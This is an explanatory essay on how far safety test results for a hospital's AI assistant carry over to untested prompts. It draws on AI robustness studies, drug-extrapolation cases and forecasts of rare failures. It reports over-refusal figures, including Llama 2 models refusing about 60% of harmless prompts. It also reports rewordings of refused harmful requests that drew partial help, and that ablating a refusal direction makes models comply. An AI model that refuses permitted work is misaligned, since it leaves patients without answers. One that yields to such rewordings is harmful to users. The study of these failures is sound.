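*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a bound of the same form to limit how much a model's rate of unsafe answers can change when further training changes its weights. It does not estimate the bound's constant, which can be large, according to the paper. If the model always picks the most likely word, its output changes abruptly when a different word becomes the most likely. A small edit to a prompt could cause the same abrupt change.

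### Harmless prompts that a model refuses

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, measured how uneven the boundary between answering and refusing is. They took 2,000 seed prompts, harmless requests that sound risky, from three public test sets and generated five rewordings of each. They kept a rewording only if it passed three automatic checks:

- Its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 to the original's.
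- Its overlap with the original, measured on characters, was no more than 0.90.
- A combination of three safety classifiers gave it a middling risk score, between 0.30 and 0.70.

The resulting collection, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts (the counts of accepted and refused prompts add up to 10,724). Anonto and colleagues gave them to nine models with random word choice turned off, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't".

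For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues found the five accepted prompts with the most similar embeddings. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and each of those neighbours. The score combines differences in the embeddings of individual words (40%), in the probabilities the model assigned to those words (10%) and in how predictable the whole prompt was to the model (50%). The last column of the table shows how many refused prompts averaged 0.75 or more, which they treat as severe confusion.

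| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Share of refused prompts with severe confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.1% | 29.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B had nearly the same refusal rate, refusing 499 and 500 prompts respectively, but 204 of Mistral's refusals had a high confusion score, compared with only two of Qwen's.

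The score in the last column measures differences in processing, not the share of rewordings that changed the verdict. Every refused prompt is compared with five accepted neighbours, however far away they are, and these are not always rewordings of the same request. An original and its rewordings make at most six prompts, so if a model refuses two of them, at most four accepted ones remain, and each refused prompt must have at least one neighbour from a different original. The Llama 2 models refused most of the collection, so many of their comparisons were probably between different requests.

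ParaGuard also tests only for mistaken refusals, because all its prompts are supposed to be harmless. It shows that the boundary is uneven but doesn't measure how often models give unsafe help. For the hospital, refusing an urgent question about a dose may itself be a failure, and ParaGuard would then be direct evidence about one of the hospital's risks.

### Harmful requests, reworded

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, looked for the more dangerous mistake, which is assuming that a model that refused a harmful request will also refuse close variants of it. Heverin collected harmful requests that two older OpenAI models had refused (65 for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-4.1), tested 25 variants of each request using five kinds of rewriting, and classified the responses by hand as refusals, partial help or full help.

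Both models had refused every original request, but GPT-4o gave at least partial help on 4.37% of the variants and GPT-4.1 on 5.28%. At least one variant received such help for 27.7% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 31.8% of those to GPT-4.1.

GPT-4o's failures were also clustered. Only 18 of the 65 requests (28%) had any failures, with about four each. If the failures had fallen on variants at random, about 1 − 0.9563^25 = 67% of requests would have had at least one. The type of content requested mattered more than the style of rewriting. GPT-4.1 failed on 24.0% of variants asking for the text of ransom notes, 9.3% of those asking for programs that record keystrokes, and none of those asking for other malicious code.

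Some variants asked for a more general or less detailed answer than the original, so partial help may not always have been a failure. Heverin also ran each variant only once and did not repeat the originals for comparison. Some originals might have failed too if Heverin had run them 25 times.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much a model's response to an unchanged prompt varies between runs. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the setting for how randomly the model picks its words. Depending on the model, the response to between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full help. Even with random word choice turned off, the response changed for 5% to 12% of the prompts. Larsen attributes this to small differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency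 in the judge. A tester who compares one run of the original prompt with one run of a variant can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

### When the judge changes its verdict

Judges' scores also depend on wording. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, which score an assistant's answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). One model gave two polite refusals scores of 0.98 and 0.41. Pinneri and Louizos reworded a set of answers and counted how often at least one rewording moved the score across 0.5. Among answers that started at 0.75 or above, this happened at most 0.8% of the time in each of the six models. The rate was 24% to 83% for answers between 0.25 and 0.75, and 36% to 75% for answers at 0.25 or below. That last group was probably small, because its rates include round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

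When Pinneri and Louizos also reworded answers in unusual styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, the low rate for safe answers (those that had started at 0.75 or above) rose to between 6% and 49%. A hospital that gets all its variants from one paraphrasing tool could therefore find its judge very consistent and still get erratic verdicts on answers written for real patients.

Some of the changes may have been correct, because the rewordings may not all have kept their original meaning. The same small language model wrote them and checked their meaning. In a test on sentence pairs, people had rated only 64% of the pairs it called equivalent as very similar, although a stricter confidence threshold improved this. One published example rewords "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorized people in.

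### Predicting which rewordings will fail

Running every variant many times takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which ones are worth testing this way. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from a model's internal signals. They used 500 multiple-choice exam questions with six rewrites each, and for each model kept only the questions it answered correctly in their original form. Qwen3-32B then got 193 of 2,394 rewrites wrong (8.1%), and Gemma 4 31B got 185 of 2,568 (7.2%).

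The prediction uses three numbers: how strongly the model favoured the right answer to the original question, how far the rewrite shifted the model's activations at one layer, and how much that shift grew or shrank by a later layer. Hu and colleagues tested it on questions and kinds of rewriting that were absent from its training data. The AUC was 0.953 for Qwen and 0.910 for Gemma, compared with 0.869 and 0.787 using the first number alone. They chose the layers using the same collection of questions, so these figures may be slightly too high.

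On questions from a different exam, the AUC for Qwen was still 0.926, but now the first number alone did better, at 0.956. The average predicted risk was 10.0%, four times the actual rate of 2.5%. Hu and colleagues warn that the growth of the shift is not a Lipschitz constant, because it describes only the pair of prompts on which they measured it. The failures were wrong exam answers, and nobody has shown that the same signals predict unsafe answers.

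The method looks most useful for deciding what to test next. In a search on 241 new questions, the rewrites it selected as risky failed 20.0% of the time, versus 2.5% for a low-risk comparison group.

A failure can depend on details other than a question's wording, such as the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues later tested Qwen on rewritten questions with the options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four, so a tester who had tried a single order would have missed most of them.

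### A procedure for the hospital

The hospital can apply these lessons to its question about the missed tablet as follows:

1. Decide separately for each variant what counts as a failure. The right answer may change with the variant, since a pharmacist can use details that might mislead a patient.
2. Change one thing at a time. Make separate groups of variants for wording, language, length, persona (who the user claims to be) and surrounding context, such as earlier messages or the hospital's own instructions to the assistant. Get the wordings from several sources, and have a fluent speaker check the translations.
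3. Run each variant several times with the settings that patients will get, and run the original just as often.
4. Add a group that combines the changes. The patient's question differs from the tested prompt in several of these ways at once, and an assistant that copes with each change separately may not cope with all three.
5. Report the failure rate of the worst group beside the mean, with the number of variants and runs behind each figure.

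Ten variants are almost always too few. If 5% of variants fail every time, ten randomly chosen variants all pass with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. The hospital needs 59 variants in each group to have a 95% chance of including one that fails.

If failing variants fail only some of the time, the hospital has to divide its runs between new variants and repeats. Suppose 5% of variants fail, and each of those fails on 20% of runs. With 300 runs, trying 300 variants once each has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, while trying 60 variants five times each has an 87% chance. New variants are therefore better for finding out whether any variants fail. Repeats are necessary for finding out which ones fail, and for telling the effect of a variant from ordinary variation between runs.

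Here is an invented result with 60 variants per group, where a variant counts as failing if it fails in any of its runs:

| Group | Failing variants | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0 | 0% |
| Length | 1 | 1.7% |
| Persona | 0 | 0% |
| Context | 2 | 3.3% |
| Language | 9 | 15% |
| All five | 12 | 4% |

The mean of 4% would be a poor guide for a patient who writes in Portuguese. But chance alone can make one group look worse than the others. If all five groups had a true failure rate of 4%, at least one of them would show four or more failures about 70% of the time. Nine failures would be very unlikely by chance, but if the worst group had only four or five, the hospital should test it again with new variants before drawing any conclusion.

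### Guarantees for a whole neighbourhood

Researchers can sometimes prove that a verdict holds for every variant within a certain distance, called the certified radius. The proof needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, which researchers can sometimes calculate from the network's weights but cannot get from sampling. The standard definition of L assumes inputs made of real numbers, so it does not apply directly to text. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the usual substitute, which measures the distance between two texts by the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

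*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates L in this way for small networks that sort texts into categories. The radius is the winning category's lead over the runner-up, divided by L and rounded down. With a lead of 2.6 and L = 1, the radius is 2, so no change of up to two edits can alter the verdict. On a collection of news articles, the network classified 38.80% correctly with a proof that no single edit would change the answer. For up to two edits, the figure was 13.93%.

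For large models, researchers use randomised smoothing. In a simplified version, a program randomly hides 15 words of a 20-word sentence, fills the gaps with substitutes and asks the model for a verdict. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If someone changes one word, that word is visible in only 5/20 = 25% of the copies, so no verdict's share of the vote can rise or fall by more than 25 percentage points. A verdict that won by 80% to 20% would still win, because its 60-point lead can shrink by at most 50 points. If someone changes two words, at least one is visible in 45% of the copies, so the lead could shrink by 89 points and the guarantee fails.

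Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, used a refined version with GPT-3.5 and got an average radius of 1.16 words for mathematics problems, 1.58 for film reviews and 3.51 for news articles. Even these figures may be too high, because the proof assumes that hiding a changed word makes the two sentences identical. The method fills the gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so the sentences may still differ. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, applied smoothing to GPT-4o as a detector of harmful requests and got an average radius of 2.02 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

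These guarantees cover every edit within the radius, including any an attacker would choose. Sampling cannot guarantee this, however many edits are tested. But the guarantees apply to the majority vote over altered copies, so the hospital would have to use that vote in place of the model's ordinary verdict. They also require a verdict from a fixed list, so they suit a safety filter better than an assistant that writes free text. Translating the question into Portuguese replaces nearly every word, so the translation falls far outside any of these radii.

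A much larger radius would not be desirable anyway. "Take it with food" and "take it without food" differ by one word, so a filter with a certified radius of one word around either sentence must give both the same verdict. If only one of these instructions is safe for a certain drug, the filter must be wrong about one of them.

One alternative is to seek a weaker guarantee. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies models against random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning, which are closer to the changes ordinary patients make than an attacker's worst case is.

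The neighbourhood of a tested prompt can also be defined by the model's activations. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to recognise toxic text and drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 known toxic examples. They then calculated the lowest score that any point in each box could get. Every set of boxes contained points that the classifier would wrongly pass as harmless. However, the lowest score occurs at a corner of the box, where every activation takes its worst value at once, and possibly no text produces that combination. Kezins and colleagues could not turn the points back into prompts, so the result rules out a guarantee for the whole box but does not show that any real prompt gets past the classifier.

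## Justifying the step by shared causes: how medicine extrapolates

The checks described so far look at results to see whether prompts scored as similar tend to pass or fail together. Such a pattern can stop holding for a new type of case, as happened with the robot alarms when the robot had to learn stacking. Medicine has the same problem. The anti-inflammatory drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but it killed a significant number of elderly patients once doctors began to prescribe it. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) uses this case to reject the simplest policy, assuming that results carry over unless somebody knows otherwise.

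A better policy is to ask what produces the drug's effects and whether the same causes operate in the new patients. This also answers Goodman's question about which respects matter, since two patients need to be alike only in whatever produces the effect. If the hospital could argue this way about its patient's question, it would have a causal reason for its linking premise as well as a correlation.

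### From adults to children

*ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) is the European Medicines Agency's edition of an international guideline that drug regulators adopted in August 2024. The American edition, FDA's *E11A Pediatric Extrapolation* (2024), contains non-binding recommendations. Part of the motive for extrapolating is ethical. Trials expose children to risk, so regulators want only the trials needed to answer the open questions.

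A company that wants to rely on adult data has to compare adults with children in three respects:

- **Disease.** The company asks whether the illness has the same biological origin, symptoms and course. Many causes of heart failure in adults are unlike those in children, but heart failure from dilated cardiomyopathy, in which the heart muscle stretches and weakens, is similar in both. The company could extrapolate for that group alone.
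- **Drug pharmacology.** This covers how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes the drug, and how the drug acts. Body weight usually matters most, but in newborns the immaturity of the organs matters too.
- **Response to treatment.** The same amount of drug in the blood may have a different effect. If infants lack a certain receptor for their first six months, a drug that acts only on that receptor will do nothing for them.

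The company sets out this comparison in an "extrapolation concept", which records the evidence for each similarity, how strong that evidence is, and what is still unknown. An "extrapolation plan" then describes the studies that will fill the gaps. If new findings change the assessment, the company revises the plan.

Larger gaps require a more demanding study. For partial-onset seizures, the evidence that adults and children respond alike is strong, so it may be enough to find the dose that gives children the same blood levels of the drug as adults, which pharmacologists call exposure matching. If there is more doubt, the company might also have to measure a biological marker of the drug's effect, or run a trial without a control group. If there is a great deal of doubt, it has to run a randomised controlled trial.

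For this reason the guideline drops the older labels of full, partial and no extrapolation. The disease can be nearly identical in two populations, the drug's pharmacology somewhat different and the similarity of response uncertain, and a single yes or no would hide which studies are still needed. Instead, experts from several disciplines have to judge how similar the populations are and how much uncertainty is tolerable, without a numerical scale.

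### What carries over for safety

Regulators used to consider extrapolating safety generally unacceptable, even where they accepted extrapolating efficacy (whether the drug works). The 2024 guideline relaxes this. A company may now use what it knows about harm in adults, in adolescents or from related drugs to decide how much safety data to collect from children. Sometimes the safety data it gathers while studying efficacy in children will be enough. In limited circumstances, such as when robust clinical information already exists, it may need no new data of any kind from children.

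Even a justified extrapolation can miss risks that only children face. Corticosteroids slow growth in children before puberty, which no trial in adults could have revealed because adults have stopped growing. The plan has to address such risks, if necessary by following children for years after approval. The guideline gives four examples of drugs that need extra thought about safety data from children: those in an entirely new class, those with known age-related risks, those with serious findings in adults that would matter especially in children, and those whose effective dose is close to a harmful one. It also discourages companies from picking an arbitrary number of children for the safety data.

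A drug has one or two intended effects and many possible harmful ones, so similarity in efficacy is much easier to establish than similarity in safety. The same is true of an AI assistant. Evidence that it gives useful answers to both short and long questions does not rule out a harm that can occur only in long conversations, such as confusing the patient's current tablets with ones she mentioned thirty messages earlier.

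### How much weight the adult data should get

Suppose 20 of 1,000 adults (2%) and 4 of 40 children (10%) who take a drug have a serious side effect. One way to estimate the children's true rate is to start with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate is before seeing the data, and update it with the data. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, and the resulting estimate after s events in n patients is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Using only the children's data, that is 5/42, or 11.9%.

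To borrow from the adults, the analyst adds their data multiplied by a weight w between 0 and 1, a method that statisticians call a power prior:

estimated rate = (1 + 4 + 20w) / (2 + 40 + 1,000w).

| Weight w | Number of adults this amounts to | Estimated rate in children |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.9% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.0% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.4% |

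The middle column is the effective sample size of the borrowed data, which EMA recommends comparing with the number of patients in the new trial. Even at a weight of 0.1, the adults count two and a half times as much as the children. At full weight, the analyst would be 95% sure that the children's rate of serious events is below about 3.2%, although one child in ten in the trial had one.

The weight expresses a judgement about how similar adults and children are in whatever causes this side effect, and that judgement cannot come from the adult data. Suppose the regulator will accept an estimated rate of up to 5%. The drug then passes only if the weight is above about 0.097. The guideline suggests looking for such tipping points when judging efficacy, and they are just as useful for judging safety. Two experts who would choose weights of 0.3 and 0.6 don't need to resolve their disagreement,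 because the drug passes at both weights.

The children's results may also contradict the judgement. If their true rate were the adult 2%, four or more events among 40 children would occur only 0.8% of the time, so giving the adult data full weight is hard to defend. Some methods adjust for this automatically. In one, the analyst divides the prior between two hypotheses, for example 50% for "children are like the adults" and 50% for "the adults are irrelevant", with a uniform prior under the second. Exactly four events have a probability of 0.94% under the first hypothesis and 2.44% under the second, so the probability of the first falls from 50% to 0.94/(0.94 + 2.44), or 28%, and the estimated rate is about 9%. If only one child had had an event, the probability of the first hypothesis would have risen to 94%.

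The result still depends on the starting judgement. An analyst who begins 90% sure that children are like the adults ends up 78% sure, with an estimate of 4.5%. A small trial also often misses a real difference. If the children's true rate were 6%, three times the adult rate, a trial of 40 children would still have a 30% chance of showing at most one event. The method would then wrongly put more weight on the adult data.

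The guideline describes these methods for efficacy trials and recommends that companies always report the children's results separately as well. The hospital should likewise report the results for each language separately. If the assistant failed on 20 of 1,000 English prompts and 4 of 40 Portuguese ones, an evaluator who reports only 24 failures in 1,040 gives the English results full weight, perhaps without meaning to.

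### TGN1412

In March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells called T cells through the CD28 receptor. The company TeGenero was developing it to treat autoimmune diseases and a blood cancer. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that the men's headaches began within 50 to 90 minutes. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys, because their immune systems had released large amounts of signalling proteins called cytokines. All of them survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and one for 16.

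TeGenero had relied on a specific similarity between people and its test animals. According to *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010), the company ruled out rodents because the antibody bound poorly to their CD28. It chose two species of macaque monkey because the outer part of their CD28 had the same sequence as the human one and bound the antibody about as strongly. The monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 mg per kilogram for four weeks.

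Sims, in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, reconstructs how this became a dose for people. Adjusted for body size, 50 mg/kg in a monkey corresponds to about 16 mg/kg in a human. A standard safety factor of ten would have given 1.6 mg/kg, but TeGenero used a factor of 160, which gave 0.1 mg/kg. Dividing the monkeys' safe dose by any number helps only if monkeys react to the drug in roughly the way people do. Sims also uses the human receptor to calculate the dose that would occupy about 10% of the CD28 on a person's T cells. That dose is roughly 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received. By the same calculation, their dose occupied about 90%. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* later measured 45% to 80%, still far above 10%.

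TeGenero relied on a real similarity between the monkey and human receptors. Some critics suspected that the receptors were not identical, and Attarwala cites a difference of up to 4% in the part that the antibody binds. But *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports the CD28 sequences of 25 monkeys, and the outer part matched the human version completely.

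The antibody probably affected people and macaques differently because different cells carry its receptor, CD28, in each species. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* points to effector memory T cells, which have responded to an infection before and can react quickly to another. In people these cells carry CD28, but in macaques they lose it as they mature, so the antibody could not bind to the monkey cells that would otherwise have released the cytokines. This may not be the full explanation. *Living in LALA land* argues that another part of the antibody, the Fc region, was also needed to activate the cells and that researchers have underestimated its role.

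Attarwala notes that some cytokines rose moderately in the treated animals, which was a hint of the danger, and that TeGenero did too few tests on human cells. *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, in Science|Business, reports that the official inquiry found no sign of anything except the drug acting on its intended target. The inquiry saw an "inherent hazard" in drugs whose action is specific to one species, because other animals will react to them more weakly.

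Doctors could follow the inquiry's most useful advice without understanding the mechanism. In such trials, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, they should give the first dose to one person and wait. The London team had started a new infusion every ten minutes, and Attarwala reports that the first volunteer was already ill when the last received his. Waiting two hours would have spared most of the men, even though nobody yet knew about the memory cells.

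Attarwala describes a second failure, in which the animals and the patients took the drug for different lengths of time. Animals had tolerated the antiviral drug fialuridine at a hundred times the human dose, and a pilot study that treated 43 patients for two or four weeks had raised no safety concerns. In the next trial, a patient's liver began to fail in the thirteenth week, and five patients died. When researchers later gave the drug to woodchucks for longer, the animals did well for eight weeks and began to sicken around the twelfth. A test of single messages has the same weakness if the assistant's mistakes build up over a conversation.

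### The extrapolator's circle

With hindsight, TeGenero should have compared which T cells carry CD28 in monkeys and in people. But to know that this comparison mattered, the company would have needed to know how the drug harms people, which the animal tests were supposed to reveal. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). We extrapolate because we cannot study the target directly, but to justify the step, we need to know that the target resembles what we studied in the causally relevant respects. If we knew that much about the target, we apparently would not need to extrapolate.

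Steel replies that we need only part of that knowledge. Trott explains his method, called comparative process tracing, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Researchers first work out each step of the causal chain in the animal. They then compare the animal with humans only at the steps where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. Late steps are especially informative if every effect of the drug has to pass through them. If such a step turns out the same in both species, any earlier differences did not affect the result.

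Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, while mice seemed to resist it, so researchers had to find out which animal was the better guide to humans. They could not feed people aflatoxin, and surveys of people who had eaten it were hard to interpret because many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice made the poison harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation as rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole process in a living person.

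Howick and colleagues doubt that this works in general, mainly because knowledge of mechanisms is so often incomplete. Some patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors believed that these beats raised the risk of sudden death. Drugs that suppress the beats should therefore have saved lives. In a randomised trial, 4.5% of patients given one of two such drugs died of cardiac arrest or a disturbed heart rhythm within about ten months, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo. Extra beats came late in the supposed chain, so a follower of Steel might well have compared them. But the drugs also affected survival in some other way, which that comparison would have missed. Howick and colleagues add that a mechanism seen in the laboratory may not work the same way outside it.

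Khosrowi (2019) raises a different objection in *Extrapolation of causal effects*. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the researchers were explaining something that had happened. More often, the aim is to predict the effect of something nobody has tried yet. Bed nets treated with insecticide reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but in some places people have used them for fishing. Researchers can't get figures on how people in a new region use the nets until the nets have been handed out, which is too late for a prediction.

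Khosrowi suggests testing the parts of the chain that can be tested. Researchers can expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask residents what they would do with a free net. People sometimes misjudge or misreport their future behaviour, so their answers are weak evidence, but Khosrowi argues that this is better than hoping the two regions are alike. The hospital is in the same position as the people with the nets, because none of its patients has used the assistant yet.

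### Correcting for a known difference

Sometimes the causes are the same in both populations, but a condition that affects the outcome is more common in one of them. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when results can be corrected for this difference, and they call this property transportability. They draw a diagram of the causes and mark every variable that may behave differently in the second population. They can then derive from the diagram whether results from the first population determine the answer for the second, and by what formula.

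Suppose the drug's side effect depends on the kidneys. Of the 1,000 adults, 800 had good kidney function and 8 of them had a serious event (1%), while 200 had poor kidney function and 12 of them had one (6%). Among the children who will take the drug, half have poor kidney function. If that is the only relevant difference, the analyst keeps the rate for each group and changes the proportions:

rate in children = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%.

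In Pearl and Bareinboim's notation this is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z),

where do(x) means giving the drug, y is the serious event, z is kidney function, the sum runs over the values of z, and the star marks the new population. It is the earlier formula for total risk, with the children's shares in place of the adults'. At a true rate of 3.5%, four or more events among 40 children would occur about 5% of the time, compared with 0.8% at a rate of 2%. Kidney function could therefore explain part of the gap between the children and the adults.

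The calculation depends on the diagram being correct. If the children's kidneys were as healthy as the adults', but their laboratory used a stricter cut-off and labelled half of them "poor", the analyst would see exactly the same shares. The populations would then differ in the labels, which don't affect the risk of the side effect, so the right answer would be 2% and the correction would introduce an error. More data on the shares wouldn't show which diagram is right, so somebody has to know how the laboratory works.

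Khosrowi examines similar corrections in economics and finds that they account only for differences in how common a factor is. The factor may also have a stronger effect, or the opposite effect, in the second population. Extra lessons may help pupils in one school and harm them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs them. If poor kidney function raised the risk to 15% in children, the true rate would be 8%, but the formula would still give 3.5%. Finding this out would take data on children with poor kidney function, which leads back to the extrapolator's circle.

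The hospital could reweight its results in this way if its test set had too few long conversations. Reweighting would not correct for a difference between the long test conversations and real ones, in which a patient may change her mind or mention a second illness.

### Shared causes for two prompts

Trott argues that many difficulties in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation. Justifying a step from one prompt to another by shared causes would require claiming that the same process inside the model produces the safe answer to both, since a shared subject or similar wording is not a shared cause.

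A plausible chain for the tested English question about a missed tablet is that the model recognises a question about a dose, recalls which drug it is, retrieves the safe limit, and treats the danger as a reason to advise against the extra tablets. Following Steel, the hospital would ask where the patient's question is most likely to differ. It could differ at recall, because she named her drug many messages ago, and at the safe limit, which the model may retrieve less reliably in Portuguese. The hospital can test these separately, by asking the assistant to name the drug at the end of many long conversations and by asking for dose limits in Portuguese. These tests serve the same purpose as the experiment with local mosquitoes.

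They have the weakness that Howick and colleagues found in medicine, because the causal chain is a guess. Perhaps the model gave a safe answer in English only because it adds "ask your pharmacist" to anything that mentions tablets. In that case, good recall and accurate limits are weak evidence of what the model will do for the patient. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside models, could in principle replace the guess with knowledge.

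The probes discussed earlier find activations that accompany unsafe answers, as extra heartbeats accompanied sudden deaths, but they do not show that the activations cause those answers. To show that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Arditi and colleagues did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each of 13 open models, they found a pattern of activations that controlled refusal. Removing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence that refusals share a cause, but it is less useful for the hospital, because a patient with an urgent question needs a correct answer, which depends on facts as well as caution.

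There is also evidence of a shared cause across languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three languages shared much of the processing in the middle of the model, and changing the shared part changed the answer in all three. The hospital would want evidence of the same kind for dose questions in English and Portuguese. But giving opposites is a far simpler task than giving medical advice, and the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The hospital would probably also have to ask the developer to do the work, since companies that sell access to a model seldom let customers see its activations.

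A version of the extrapolator's circle arises here too, because comparing activations on the patient's question requires running the model on it, and whoever does that could simply read the answer. Examining the activations can still add information that a single safe answer cannot. The activations before the first word of the answer hardly vary from run to run, and they might show that the model came close to answering differently. The assistant could also check them before it replies and pass doubtful questions to a pharmacist. That protects the patient, but it assesses each question only when it arrives. To extend a verdict to questions that nobody has asked yet, the hospital would need to know that a whole class of questions triggers the same process. It can check a sample of the class, but it would still need to establish how the sample relates to the rest.

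### Where the comparison with medicine fails

Unlike patients, who do not look for doses that will harm them, some users look for prompts that make an assistant misbehave. These users may learn to get around the very mechanism that keeps the assistant's answers safe in ordinary use.

Biology also changes much more slowly than AI models do. The human liver handles aflatoxin as it did when researchers first compared it with the rat's, so their work is still useful. Developers retrain or replace their models every few months, and the new model may give the same answers to the tested prompts by a different process. Researchers who have traced a mechanism in one version can therefore only hypothesise that the next version uses it too.

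Introducing an assistant can change its target population, though this is less of a problem in medicine than in social policy. Trott retells one of Steel's examples, an irrigation scheme that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. At first everyone gained, but then the landowners found that two harvests left too little time for hand labour, and rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. Similarly, patients at the hospital who now telephone a pharmacist with difficult questions may ask the assistant instead because it answers at night, and it would then get harder questions than any in the pilot.

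The hospital's task is much easier in one respect, because it can run more tests without putting anyone at risk. Regulators accept limited data from children partly because every further trial puts children at risk. The hospital can run another thousand test prompts in Portuguese at little cost, so it has no good reason to extrapolate to cases it can write down and run.

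## Estimating the worst untested cases from the tested ones

The hospital can write and run a few thousand more prompts, but its patients may send 100,000 questions in the first year. If one bad answer could kill someone, the hospital needs to know about the most dangerous of those questions. Averaging the results of similar tested prompts will not help, because the average can never be higher than the worst tested result. Yet if 1,000 tested prompts and 100,000 later questions come from the same source, there is a 99% chance that the most dangerous of them all is untested.

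Engineers have the same problem when they use a few decades of river levels to decide how high to build a flood wall. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses only the largest measurements and how fast they grow as the record gets longer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

Such a method can't work from a list of passes, so Jones and colleagues use failure probabilities instead. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. This is the failure probability f(x) when that behaviour counts as the failure. Two prompts that have passed every test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a trillion, and the forecast depends on that difference.

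### From 1,000 prompts to 100,000

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every tested prompt. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated how likely the model was to write one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. Sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones is closer to what a tester wants to know, but it costs far more.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A score can be any number, however large, and still corresponds to a probability below 1, so extending a line through the scores cannot produce an impossible forecast.
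3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ, which is roughly 1/1,000 at the highest of 1,000 scores and 10/1,000 at the tenth. The line is ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S = 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints a minus sign before b, which is a slip.)

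Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that corresponds to ψ(n). Undoing the conversion in step 2 gives

−ln Q(n) = e^(−ψ(n)) = e^((ln n + b)/a) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

The right-hand side is a constant times a power of n, so Jones and colleagues call the relationship a power law. Because a is negative, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

Suppose −ln Q(n) is 6 at 100 prompts and 3 at 1,000. It has halved, so it should halve again with each further factor of ten:

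| Number of prompts, n | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.5 | 22% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.75 | 47% |

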